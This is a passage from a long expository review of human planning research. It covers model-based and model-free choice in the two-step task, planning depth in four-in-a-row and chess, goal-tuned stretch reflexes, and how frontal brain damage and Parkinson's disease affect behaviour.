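The strategies lead to different choices only after the unusual screen, which appears in about 30% of rounds. After a win, purely model-free people would repeat their first choice equally often whichever screen they had seen, while purely model-based people would be less likely to repeat it if the win followed the unusual screen.

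Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Overall, players were more likely to repeat a choice after winning, but this effect depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. Of the 17 players, 14 showed a clear overall effect of winning, 10 showed a clear dependence on the screen, and 7 showed both. When the researchers fitted the mixture to each player's choices, the median *w* was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59.

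### What the weight measures

Every choice in the model depends on both values, and *w* sets how much each one counts, so a *w* of 0.39 doesn't mean that people planned 39% of their choices. A player with that *w* might work out where A and B lead in all 201 rounds and still give the answer less weight than the memory of recent wins. Someone who planned carefully in some rounds and not at all in others could also end up with a *w* in between, because Daw and colleagues' model assumes that the weight stays constant throughout the game.

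Even a *w* of 0.5 does not give planning half the influence on a choice. In the example, the model-free values favoured A by 0.25, but the model-based values favoured B by only 0.10, because B is not a sure way to reach the blue screen. The combined values would favour B only if *w* were above 0.71 (0.25 ÷ 0.35). A player with the typical *w* of 0.39 would lean towards A, as would one with a *w* of 0.65. The weight is the number that makes a particular set of equations best fit a person's choices, and its meaning would change in a game with other odds.

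The remaining weight in the mixture, 1 − *w*, is a doubtful measure of habit. A model-free value falls whenever the action is no longer rewarded, whereas a habit in the classical sense does not depend on the outcome. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, therefore uses the task to measure model-based control only. Many researchers still treat model-free choice in this task as habitual, as *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* does.

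Two findings give reason to doubt that model-free choice is habit. If it were, it should become more common with practice, yet Economides and colleagues (2015) found that longer training made people more model-based. Gillan and colleagues (2015) found no relation between people's model-free scores and their habits in a devaluation test. Both results have other possible explanations, since practice may teach people how the game works, and devaluation tests often fail to detect habits. Some theories of habit don't involve stored values, and *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers whether apparently model-free choices are really sequences of actions carried out as a unit.

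### Carpets, winds and genies

The mixed result was easy to repeat. Kool and colleagues tested more than 200 people on the original game in their 2016 paper, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* The psychologists Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare began to doubt the usual interpretation when rewards in their own experiment sometimes had a negative effect that neither strategy could explain. In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall concluding that their participants must have misunderstood the game.

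The researchers rewrote the instructions as a story. In one version, the player is a musician who earns gold coins by playing the flute to genies. There are two magic carpets, and each normally flies to its own mountain, but strong winds sometimes force it to land on the other one. Each mountain has two lamps, and a genie pays only if he is in the mood for music. The odds were the same as in the original game, but players now knew why a carpet might land on the wrong mountain. A second version used spaceships.

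Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) reported in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people who received such instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. Their earlier conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), gives the fitted weights.

| Version of the game | Median *w* | Middle half of players |
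|---|---|---|
| Original (17 people) | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Repeat by Kool and colleagues (206 people) | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpets | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceships | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

Across the two stories, 45 people played the game. Feher da Silva and Hare argue that a weight of 0.76 need not mean that players used some model-free control. A person can plan with a wrong idea of how the game works, and the standard analysis will then make that planning look like a mixture of planning and model-free control.

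They demonstrated this by simulating players that only planned. Some of these players wrongly assumed that choosing a particular first-stage character was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. Others learned a lot from the result when they reached the usual screen (a learning rate of 0.8) and little when they reached the unusual one (0.2), as a person might if they dismissed the unusual screen as a fluke. The analysis classified both kinds as partly model-free.

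In the invented example, the uneven learning rates produce this effect. After a win on the usual pink screen, the value of the pink character rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16 (0.78 against 0.62). After a win on the unusual blue screen, the value of the blue character rises only to 0.6, which puts B ahead of A by 0.04 (0.57 against 0.53). Averaged over the two cases, winning makes this player more likely to repeat the first choice. An analyst would take that as a sign of model-free control, even though the player worked out where both characters led every time.

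Some of the evidence that real people made such mistakes comes from the spaceship game, in which different opening displays could mean the same thing. Model-free values are tied to a particular display, so if people relied on them, a win should affect the next choice less when the next round opens with a different display. Feher da Silva and Hare found that winning had a similar effect whether or not the display changed. People had apparently understood what the displays meant but misunderstood something else about the game.

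The explanation could explain away almost any failure to plan. If every apparently model-free choice might come from planning with some wrong model, no pattern of choices can count against planning until somebody specifies the model and tests it. The analysis can also misclassify stored values as planning. A player could learn from experience that B tends to win during spells when the blue screen often gives rewards, and choose B at those times without working out where it leads.

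### A larger test of the magic carpets

In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the carpet experiment in Madrid. They registered their methods in advance and gave 59 students the improved instructions, a quiz on the rules and 50 practice flights. The instructions strengthened the model-based part of people's choices. But winning also made people more likely to repeat a choice whatever the route, which would not happen if they had all planned with a correct model.

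The students were less model-based than Feher da Silva and Hare's players in the earlier carpet experiment. Their average *w* was about 0.25 lower, though with a wide margin of uncertainty (0.09 to 0.41). Excluding students who got any question about the rules wrong made no meaningful difference. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because someone who answers a quiz correctly may still start to believe in lucky carpets after a run of wins.

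In the ordinary game, the carpets and lamps change position at random. Another 59 students played with the positions fixed, so that each carpet always went with the same finger. This strengthened the tendency to repeat whatever had won, as one would expect if part of that tendency is a learned link between a picture and a movement. The evidence for this increase is modest (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test), and the fitted *w* hardly differed between the two groups.

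Instructions clearly affect how people choose, but it would be premature to say that they remove model-free choice. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, tested healthy volunteers and people with obsessive-compulsive and other disorders before and after explaining how a similar game worked. Before the explanation, rewards directly strengthened the actions that came before them, and only a minority of players became model-based through experience alone.

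### Whether people plan more when it pays

Planning takes effort, so people might plan more when it earns them more. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people relied less on planning when it required more computation for the same reward. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can learn from experience, without being told, that planning is useful in a particular setting.

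Their game had two opening screens, each with its own pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. An alien on each planet gave between 0 and 9 points, and the amounts changed gradually. Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and does well, and the next round opens with the second pair. A model-based player will choose the ship in that pair that flies to the red planet. A model-free player has learned only that the first ship is good, and can't choose it in this round.

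In the first 125 rounds, the opening screen changed in 80% of rounds for 71 students and stayed the same in 80% for another 69. Planning is more useful when the screen keeps changing, because a player can rarely repeat the choice that was just rewarded. Both groups then played 125 more rounds in which the screen changed half the time. The game was now the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they had learned earlier or from chance.

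In these later rounds, the students who had seen frequent changes had an average *w* of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the others. The difference was fairly small, at 0.4 standard deviations, and it depended on the fitted model. When Held and colleagues analysed the choices more directly, by checking how often people returned to a planet after a better or worse result than expected, they found no reliable difference between the groups. The students who had seen few changes stuck with the same ships more often, whether or not those ships had paid off.

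It is somewhat surprising that the students adjusted at all, since they received course credit however many points they won. Planning also earned few extra points. In Held and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between *w* and points was only 0.17 when the screen changed often, and close to zero when it mostly stayed the same.

Clearer instructions for the original game make people's choices more model-based and also reduce the mental effort they spend on it. This is another problem for the idea that people plan less to save effort, which implies that more planning should take more effort. A player who understands the game may find it easier to think about where the carpets go than to keep puzzling over a run of wins and losses.

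### Brain activity at the moment of choice

People's choices alone cannot show when they worked out what to do. The man with the bakery bun might compare the two buses at the stop tomorrow morning. Or he might decide while still eating that he should catch the other bus next time, and act on that decision tomorrow. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* points out that people can spread the credit for a reward to other starting points as soon as they receive it, which produces the same choices as looking ahead later.

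Brain scans can show when people think about the next step. Twenty people played a version of the game in which they first chose between two faces or two tools. Each face or tool always led to the same kind of picture, either scenes or body parts. Different areas of the brain respond to these two kinds of picture, so activity in those areas could show which kind a player expected before it appeared. On 68 of the 272 rounds, the second stage showed only grey boxes, so the activity on those rounds could not come from seeing the pictures.

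People whose choices were more model-based showed more activity in the brain area that responds to the kind of picture they were heading towards than in the area for the other kind. The relationship held when the researchers looked only at rounds where the player headed for the same kind of picture as in the round before, so a lingering response to different pictures does not explain it. This is good evidence that some people think about the next stage when they choose. But the analysis included only 20 people, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain (p = 0.04 in the main analysis and 0.03 in the stricter one).

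The scans support the idea that people looked ahead, which planning requires, but they cannot confirm that people compared their options. The study measured how much more a person's brain represented the chosen destination than the rejected one. Someone who had already decided to go to the scenes might picture them while pressing the button, which would increase this difference. Someone who compared both destinations might represent both, which would reduce it.

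Daw and colleagues scanned the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that responds when a reward is better or worse than expected. They expected its activity to follow model-free prediction errors, but it reflected a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions, in proportions that matched each player's choices. This led them to question whether a separate model-free learner exists. Later analyses found flaws in the statistics behind such mixed signals and, after correcting them, found no evidence of model-free prediction errors in that area. The original scans are therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how the brain divides model-free and model-based learning.

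### From the game to daily life

The game shows that many people can use what they know about a chain of events within two seconds, with characters they cannot read. It is weak evidence of how often they do so unprompted. The experimenter presents a new choice every few seconds and participants have nothing else to do, whereas a person at home may go a whole morning without treating anything as a choice.

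The small stakes may make people look less inclined to plan than they are. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, which relates behaviour in the game to self-control in daily life, players completed 500 rounds for a bonus of up to €5, or at most one cent a round. The same people may plan much more carefully when choosing a mortgage. On the other hand, the game hardly tests the effect of years of repetition, since Daw and colleagues used only 201 rounds and found no trend towards habit during them.

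It is also unclear whether instructions make the game more or less like ordinary life. New employees usually have to work out for themselves how an office runs, and the players who received no explanation mostly repeated choices that had been rewarded. But people usually know a good deal about why buses get diverted or shops run out of bread, and the carpet story seems to have helped by supplying causes of that kind.

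A low score on the two-step task may reflect the task more than the person's ability to plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no evidence of model-based planning in the task even among healthy people, although it was meant to be a simpler test than the board game four-in-a-row, which the researchers also used to measure planning. The two-step task may still be useful for comparing people, since *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports that model-based behaviour in it helped to predict what became of drinking intentions outside the laboratory.

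Held and colleagues go further and suggest that grocery shops could promote healthier choices by moving products around, so that customers have to think about what they want. The idea has some support, since students who changed university did lose some of their old routines. But the spaceship experiment followed people only for the next 125 rounds of the same game, and a shopper who can't find a product may just as easily buy whatever is nearest.

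## How many steps ahead people plan

An action counts as planned whether the person looked one step ahead or ten, so even an accurate count of planned actions would not show how much planning went into each. The two-step task cannot measure this either, because each round has only two stages. To measure how far ahead people look, researchers need a problem with more possibilities than anyone can work through, so they have often used board games.

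### Searching a tree of moves

Someone who chooses among *K* options at each of *N* steps faces *K*ᴺ possible sequences. Two options at each of three steps give only eight sequences (2³), but in chess, with about 30 moves available each turn, two moves by each player give about 810,000 (30⁴). Researchers draw these sequences as a tree, in which each choice splits into branches and the depth is the number of steps considered. The review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes searching such a tree as the dominant model of human planning.

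In brain recordings described in the review, people went through an imagined sequence at about 0.8 seconds per step. At that pace, searching even the small tree of eight sequences would take about 11 seconds, because it contains 14 separate steps (2 + 4 + 8). Other recordings suggest a much faster process, at 0.04 to 0.2 seconds per step, and researchers do not yet know whether the two processes serve the same function. At either speed, people have to leave most of a large tree unexplored.

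Players can shorten the search by using a rule of thumb that scores a position without looking further, such as adding up the pieces each side has left in chess. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Black chooses between two moves. The rule of thumb scores the position after the first move (A) at 2.3 and after the second (B) at 1.8, so Black looks further into A. White has three plausible replies, which lead to positions worth 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3 to Black. White will presumably choose the reply that is worst for Black, so A is worth only 0.3. B now looks better, so Black examines it next. Computer scientists call this *best-first search*, because the player always extends the line of play that looks best so far.

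Players can save more time by *pruning*, which means dropping a branch without looking further along it. If Black ignored any move that scored more than 0.4 below the best one, Black would drop B immediately, because it scores 0.5 below. Black would then not return to B after finding the flaw in A, so pruning can make a player miss the better move.

### Four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game similar to noughts and crosses, on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, in which the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so players constantly meet ones they have never seen.

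The researchers wrote a program that plays as a person might. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty. Leaving out some details, the score is

*V* = sum over all patterns *i* of *wᵢ* × (number the player has − number the opponent has),

where the weight *wᵢ* is how much the player values that pattern. The program then runs a best-first search with pruning. To make human-like mistakes, it overlooks some patterns at random and adds a random error to each score.

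Nobody can observe how far a player looks ahead, so the researchers inferred it from the moves. A player who repeatedly blocks threats that are still several moves away is probably searching deeper than one who blocks only immediate threats. The researchers found the program settings, including the weights, the amount of search and the rate of oversights, that best predicted each player's moves. They then ran the program with those settings and recorded the length of the sequence of best moves for both sides that it worked out before choosing a move. The average length is the player's estimated planning depth.

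In games among 40 people, the program correctly predicted 41% of the moves that had not been used to set it up. That is far better than guessing among the empty squares, and versions without a tree search predicted moves less accurately than the full program. It also predicted, to some extent, how long people would think about each move (the average correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.35).

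The researchers tracked the eye movements of another ten people. They tended to look at the squares the program considered (an average correlation of 0.54), and branches up to seven moves deep contributed to the correlation. This is better evidence of searching than the response times, because it concerns which moves people had in mind. But players may also look at a square because of the pieces around it, without imagining later moves.

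Three further comparisons tested whether estimated depth changes when it should. The changes below are calculated from the trends van Opheusden and colleagues report.

| People | Comparison | Change in depth | Change in playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in the laboratory | Fifth session against first | About 1 step deeper | About 90 points higher |
| 1,000 users of a phone app | Games 81–100 against games 1–20 | About 0.9 steps deeper | About 90 points higher |
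| 30 in the laboratory | 20 seconds per move against 5 | About 0.6 steps deeper | No reliable change |

In both practice studies, estimated planning depth rose from a little over five steps to about six. Players in the laboratory study gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, so they would be expected to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they did not plan deeper simply by taking longer.

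The "experts" in this research had far less experience than a chess master. The laboratory group had played against the computer for about three and a half hours, and the phone users had played 100 games. Deeper planning also does not always help. People under less time pressure planned further ahead but overlooked more patterns, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

### What a depth of five means

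Most of van Opheusden and colleagues' estimates were between 4 and 6 steps, counting both players' moves. A player who plans five steps ahead considers three moves of their own and two replies. These estimates are higher than players themselves tended to report and higher than earlier studies had found.

The program may be part of the reason. Its random errors add up along each branch, so it plans later moves less firmly than the first few. It also stops searching at a random point, often well past the point where more searching could change its choice, whereas people tend to stop once they have a clear favourite. When the researchers added a rule for stopping sooner, the estimated depth fell. They could not tell from people's moves exactly where the rule should stop the search, but the estimated depth still increased with practice wherever they set it. The increase is therefore better established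 than the depth itself.

This matters when others use the number as a benchmark. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) compares it with the 1 to 3.5 moves that language models looked ahead in the same game, but estimates the models' planning depth from their written reasoning rather than from their choice of moves. People may also look fewer moves ahead in a game that is new to them, since *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) argues that they reason about such games with quick, shallow simulations.

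### Looking ahead or recognising the position

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts plan further ahead or recognise good moves. As Kuperwajs and colleagues recount, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players in the 1940s to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but the stronger players were better at remembering positions. In 1973, Chase and Simon found that players reconstructed positions from real games better than scrambled ones. They proposed that players store familiar groups of pieces as single units.

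If chess experts choose moves mainly by recognising positions, having less time to think should harm their play only a little. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster was only slightly weaker when playing about six other grandmasters at once, which left little time to look ahead. But in other experiments, time pressure or having to count backwards while playing harmed experts' play more than novices', as expected if experts rely more on looking ahead.

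In *Searching for answers*, a comment on the four-in-a-row study, Gobet and Waters (2023) call the study a contribution to this debate but note that the game is relatively simple. That limits what the study can show about chess, where players can spend years learning patterns. Four-in-a-row has only a few useful patterns, and the laboratory players seem to have valued them about right from the beginning. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect that experts in harder games also know better what to look for.

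Recognition and search may work together. Gobet had argued in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* that stored patterns help players to search. Consistent with this, van Opheusden and colleagues found that 19 trained players were better than 19 newcomers at reproducing the patterns that matter in the game when reconstructing positions from memory. Someone who sees these patterns more quickly can examine more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

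Practice at the game led people to plan more, although habit research might suggest they would plan less. One likely reason is that positions seldom repeat, so players cannot learn a set move for each one. Practice may well make planning unnecessary in a setting that barely changes from day to day, such as a kitchen at breakfast time.

### What people leave out

People explore the rest of the tree selectively. For *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 people to plan routes of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost a fixed amount, and some of the largest gains came right after a large loss.

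In one three-move problem, the first route lost 140, then 20, then gained 140, for a total of −20. A second route also came to −20 but avoided the large loss, and people reliably chose it. For another group, the large loss was only 70, so the first route earned 50 and people were willing to take it. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, people tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

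Huys and colleagues explained this by supposing that people sometimes stop thinking about a route when they reach a large loss, and treat whatever lies beyond it as worth nothing. If *g* is the probability of stopping there, and the person otherwise looks to the end, the average value of the route that earns 50 is

−70 + (1 − *g*) × (−20 + 140).

This falls below −20, the value of the other route, when *g* is above about 0.58. A person who gives up at the loss more often than that will tend to prefer the worse route, even though they planned.

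The fitted model suggested that 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking ahead at a large loss than elsewhere. They did so about as readily when it cost them money as when it cost nothing, so they were not adjusting the shortcut to suit the problem. People gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, but this general dislike of losses did not explain the result. Huys and colleagues regard this kind of pruning as reflex-like, because the loss triggers it regardless of the consequences. If they are right, even a carefully planned choice can depend partly on a reflex-like response.

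Other shortcuts do adapt to the problem. In one experiment, 95 people moved a spider through a web to collect points, and had to click on a location to see what it was worth. Each click took three seconds, so the clicks showed which locations they thought were worth checking. 82% of their clicks were on a route that was the most promising so far, compared with 52% for random clicking. On average, they earned about 5 points a round more than they would have by clicking at random, and about 1 point less than they would have with the best possible strategy for the same number of clicks.

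The researchers then changed where the large gains and losses could appear. When these were only at the end of each route, people tended to follow one route to its end before checking another. When they were only at the beginning, people compared the first steps. In a version that let players click anywhere, many began at the end if the largest gains and losses were there. People can evidently adjust how they plan, but the game made the benefits and drawbacks of looking ahead unusually obvious.

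A planner can also simplify the problem itself. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho and colleagues propose that people choose a version of the problem that balances how good a plan it will produce against how much detail they must keep in mind. They tested this with mazes, and their model helped predict which obstacles people were aware of and could later recall. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to driving. A driver who thinks only about the car she is overtaking has an easier problem but may hit another car in the passing lane. Thinking about that car as well is worth the extra effort, unlike thinking about the colour of the houses.

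Planning depth does not measure how much detail people leave out of their plans. A person might plan ten turns of a journey using a mental map with very little detail, or only two turns while considering the traffic, the weather and the price of parking.

### Planning outside the laboratory

The phone app comes closest to measuring planning depth in ordinary life, because people played when and where they liked. But they had chosen a game in which players who don't look ahead do badly, and failing to look ahead in ordinary activities seldom has such quick or clear consequences.

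Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million games on the chess website Lichess, in which researchers used a chess program to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each position. Players thought for longer when a deeper search would help more, and this tendency was greater among stronger players. The study measured how long players thought rather than how many moves ahead they looked, but it suggests that people can often tell when more thought would help.

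In *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues (2022) compared how far ahead people planned in a game with how they described themselves in everyday life. They had 156 people aged 8 to 25 play four-in-a-row and answer questionnaires about how much they thought about the future and how impulsively they behaved. Older participants planned further ahead in the game and described themselves as more concerned with the future and somewhat less impulsive. Once the researchers accounted for age, however, planning depth in the game was not reliably related to either self-reported trait.

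People may misjudge how much they plan, which would hide a real relationship between planning depth in a game and planning in everyday life. Still, the result doesn't support using one as a measure of the other. Kuperwajs and colleagues consider it an open question whether laboratory findings about planning hold in less constrained settings. Like the two-step task, these games cannot show how often people look ahead unprompted.

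## Reflexes and the effects of brain damage

Someone whose arm is knocked starts to correct its position within a few hundredths of a second, whereas players of four-in-a-row may take several seconds to choose a move. Diaries and text-message surveys miss such corrections because nobody reports them as something they were doing. These corrections are far too quick for planning, but some depend on what the person is trying to do.

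### Three responses to a push

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the muscle at the front of the thigh stretches. Sensors in the muscle send a signal to the spinal cord, where it passes straight to the nerve cells that make the same muscle contract, and the leg kicks. The signal does not have to reach the brain first. This *stretch reflex* also occurs in the arm, where it helps people hold a position against small disturbances.

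A sudden push on the arm triggers several responses, of which the stretch reflex is only the earliest. Kurtzer (2015) gives their timing in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*.

| Response | Time after the push | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Short-latency reflex | 20 to 45 milliseconds | The spinal cord alone |
| Long-latency reflex | About 50 to 100 milliseconds | Several pathways, including some through the brain |
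| Voluntary reaction | More than 100 milliseconds | A widespread network in the brain |

Even the spinal response is more sophisticated than a knee jerk. In experiments where a robot jolted the elbow and wrist together, the reflex in the elbow muscles was strongest when the hand moved furthest from its target, even though those muscles had stretched the least. When people held the handle with their thumb pointing down, the same bend of the wrist moved the hand the opposite way, and the reflex changed accordingly. But it was just as strong when the experimenters told people not to resist. The reflex kept the hand in place whether or not the person wanted that, much as a habit persists when its outcome has lost its value.

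The long-latency reflex does change with what the person wants. In the 1950s, P. H. Hammond found that the biceps responded 50 to 60 milliseconds after a disturbance of the elbow, and that this response depended on whether people meant to resist the movement or go along with it (described in *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions*). Crevecoeur, Thonnard and colleagues (2016), in *Long-Latency Feedback Coordinates Upper-Limb and Hand Muscles during Object Manipulation Tasks*, give the example of someone bumping into your arm at a party while you are holding a glass of wine. Your arm starts to correct its movement before you could decide to steady the glass.

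### How a goal changes a reflex

Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, tested how much notice of a goal people need before it affects their reflexes. Each participant held a robot's handle, with their hand hidden from view, and kept a dot in the centre of a display while the robot pushed gently. One of two targets, 9 cm away in opposite directions, then turned red to show where the next reach would go. Between 250 and 500 milliseconds later, the target turned green and the robot jerked the hand 3.5 cm, either towards the target or away from it. The participant then completed the reach.

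Suppose the robot jerks the right hand backwards and to the right, which stretches the chest muscle. If the target is in front and to the left, the muscle should pull hard against the jerk. If the target is behind and to the right, the jerk moves the hand towards it, so resisting would hinder the movement. A reflex that did not depend on the goal would be equally strong in both cases. The researchers therefore compared how each of three muscles around the shoulder responded to the same jerk with different targets.

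The data came from 16 people. Between 75 and 100 milliseconds after the jerk, all three muscles responded more strongly when the reach required them to shorten, even with 250 milliseconds' notice. Between 50 and 75 milliseconds, two of the muscles did so with the same notice, and the third needed 300 to 350 milliseconds' notice. The spinal response also depended on the target in the muscle at the back of the shoulder, with 300 milliseconds' notice. The chest muscle showed this effect with 350 milliseconds' notice, and the muscle at the front of the shoulder did not show it.

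The evidence for the spinal response is the weakest. Several of the results only just reached statistical significance. The chest muscle showed the effect only when it was not already working against the robot's push. When the muscle at the back of the shoulder was working against the push, the effect appeared with 300 or 350 milliseconds' notice but not reliably with more notice, which is odd if preparation causes it. It is well established that people's goals affect the long-latency reflex, but much less certain when and how they affect the spinal one.

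The long-latency reflex resembles voluntary action partly because both use the motor cortex, the area of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. Pruszynski (2014), in *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, describes experiments by Evarts and Tanji, who trained monkeys to push or pull a handle when it moved. About 20 milliseconds after the handle moved, cells in the motor cortex responded in much the same way whichever action the monkey had to make. From about 40 milliseconds, their activity depended on whether the monkey had been instructed to push or pull, and from about 70 milliseconds, so did the response of the arm muscles.

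Pruszynski also cites people with a rare condition, Klippel–Feil syndrome, in whom signals from the motor cortex on one side reach both hands. Stretching a finger muscle in one hand produces the spinal response only in that hand, but the long-latency response in both. The signal for the long-latency response must therefore have passed through the motor cortex or some higher area. The motor cortex is not solely responsible, however, since muscles can still respond in the same period without it.

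A jolt can also release a movement that the person has already prepared. Lee and Perreault (2019), in *Stabilizing stretch reflexes are modulated independently from the rapid release*, had ten people get ready to reach for one of two targets as fast as possible. On some trials, a robot jolted the arm just as the starting signal came. The muscles then began the prepared reach sooner than a voluntary reaction would allow. They also resisted the jolt more strongly if the robot had made the hand unstable in that direction. Between 50 and 75 milliseconds after the jolt, neither effect reliably changed the other, which suggests that the nervous system can stabilise the arm and start the reach separately. With only ten people, the experiment could have missed a small interaction.

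In these experiments, people know what they want to do before the jolt, and they correct for it without making another decision. The correction depends on their current goal, as goal-directed action does, but they have no time to compare options. Dewey's point that a stimulus depends on what the person is already doing applies even to these corrections.

Voluntary movements also use reflex circuits. In *Autogenic spinal excitatory circuit ensures skilled hand movements in primates*, Kim, Tomatsu and colleagues (2026) found nerve cells in the spinal cords of macaques that receive signals from the hand muscles and stimulate the same muscles. This loop adds to muscle activity during skilled, voluntary movements. An action that involves a reflex circuit is therefore not necessarily a reflex.

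### Counting blinks and corrections

There seems to be no published estimate of what share of everyday behaviour is reflexive. Researchers can count blinks, but the share those blinks make up depends on what else is counted. If the commuter in the invented morning hour blinks 15 times a minute, she blinks 900 times in the hour. Those blinks make up 99% of the total if the rest of her behaviour is counted as ten episodes of activity, but 47% if it is counted as 1,000 movements. Many blinks are also not strictly reflexes, because they happen spontaneously rather than in response to something like a puff of air.

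Posture corrections are even harder to count. A person standing in a queue adjusts their balance continuously, so there is no obvious point where one correction ends and the next begins. The strength of the response also depends on what the body is doing. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes* reports that long-latency reflexes in the lower leg are much stronger when people stand than when they lie down, even when the muscles are equally active beforehand.

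Even a reliable count of reflexes would be little help in estimating how much behaviour is planned, because reflexes rarely replace planning. People keep blinking and maintaining their balance while they decide which house to buy.

### Using whatever is there

Brain damage offers a different kind of evidence, because it can impair one way of controlling behaviour and leave others working. In 1983, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used or handled whatever objects were in front of them. A patient might see a jug and a glass on the doctor's desk and pour himself some water without being asked. Neurologists call this *utilisation behaviour*.

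According to the review *Utilization Behavior*, these patients notice no conflict between their actions and their intentions, and say they wanted to act as they did. Many of them also imitate other people. The review reports that researchers still disagree about which damage causes the behaviour and how to explain it.

The movements are orderly, so people can evidently carry out a familiar sequence without having planned it. The movements may still have a goal, however. When a doctor lays out a jug and a glass, a patient may reasonably assume that he is supposed to use them. If he later says he wanted to pour the water, that may be true or it may be a guess made afterwards. It is similarly hard to tell whether healthy people's answers to surveys about their intentions are accurate.

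A milder case gives clearer evidence that the objects matter. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* describes a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe, whom Humphreys and Forde asked to carry out routine tasks. He added no unnecessary steps when he had only the objects he needed, but when related objects lay nearby as well, he added a few, such as tearing open a teabag and pouring the leaves into the pot. Only the objects changed between the two conditions, so a general loss of skill cannot explain the difference. But this was only one patient, and he made few of these errors.

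The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria thought that frontal damage leaves the parts of an action intact but stops the patient from organising them according to a plan. One of his favourite tests, described in *Disorganized behavior on Link's cube test*, requires the patient to build a large cube from 27 small ones so that only painted surfaces show. The cube needs eight corner pieces with three painted sides, twelve edge pieces with two, six pieces with one, and a plain piece for the middle. A person who works this out can sort the pieces before starting. Luria's patients tended to start impulsively, without considering what the task required.

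### Easy errands in the wrong order

In 1991, the psychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess reported on three people with frontal brain damage from head injuries. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, the three patients did well on a wide range of standard tests but had marked difficulty with two new tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour and decide what to do first.

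One of these became the Multiple Errands Test. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* describes how patients have to buy certain items, write down certain information and get to a certain place without breaking a set of arbitrary rules. An examiner goes along and records what they leave out and which rules they break. Each errand is easy on its own, but a patient who can buy a loaf of bread may still fail to fit the baker's, the post office and a meeting into the same half hour.

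Standard tests can miss this problem because they leave the patient little to organise. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* cites Shallice and Burgess's observation that such tests rarely require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. The same is true of the two-step task and of a single move in a board game, so a good score in either may be a poor guide to how well someone manages an afternoon. The errands test predicts everyday difficulties better than standard tests do, but it is expensive, slow and hard to repeat in the same way at another hospital or shopping centre.

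The three patients show what can happen when people who otherwise reason well cannot organise their daily lives. This does not prove that they had lost the ability to plan, because a person can also fail the errands test by forgetting an errand, losing track of time or ignoring a rule they remember.

### Learning to forecast without remembering the lesson

If planning and habit depend on different parts of the brain, some patients should lose the ability to form habits while keeping other kinds of learning. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire tested this in 1996 with a game in which people learn to forecast the weather from four picture cards.

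*What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* gives the rules. Each round shows one, two or three of the four cards, which makes 14 combinations (4 + 6 + 4). The player predicts rain or sunshine and then learns what the weather was. One card goes with rain and another with sunshine, each 75% of the time. The other two also favour rain and sunshine respectively, but each is right only 57% of the time. Because the same cards can precede different weather, remembering a particular round doesn't help much, and people improve gradually.

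People with amnesia learned to forecast as well as healthy people, at least over the first 50 rounds, according to *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*. They remembered little about the game afterwards. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the game well but were poor at learning to forecast. The disease disrupts the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that researchers associate with habit learning.

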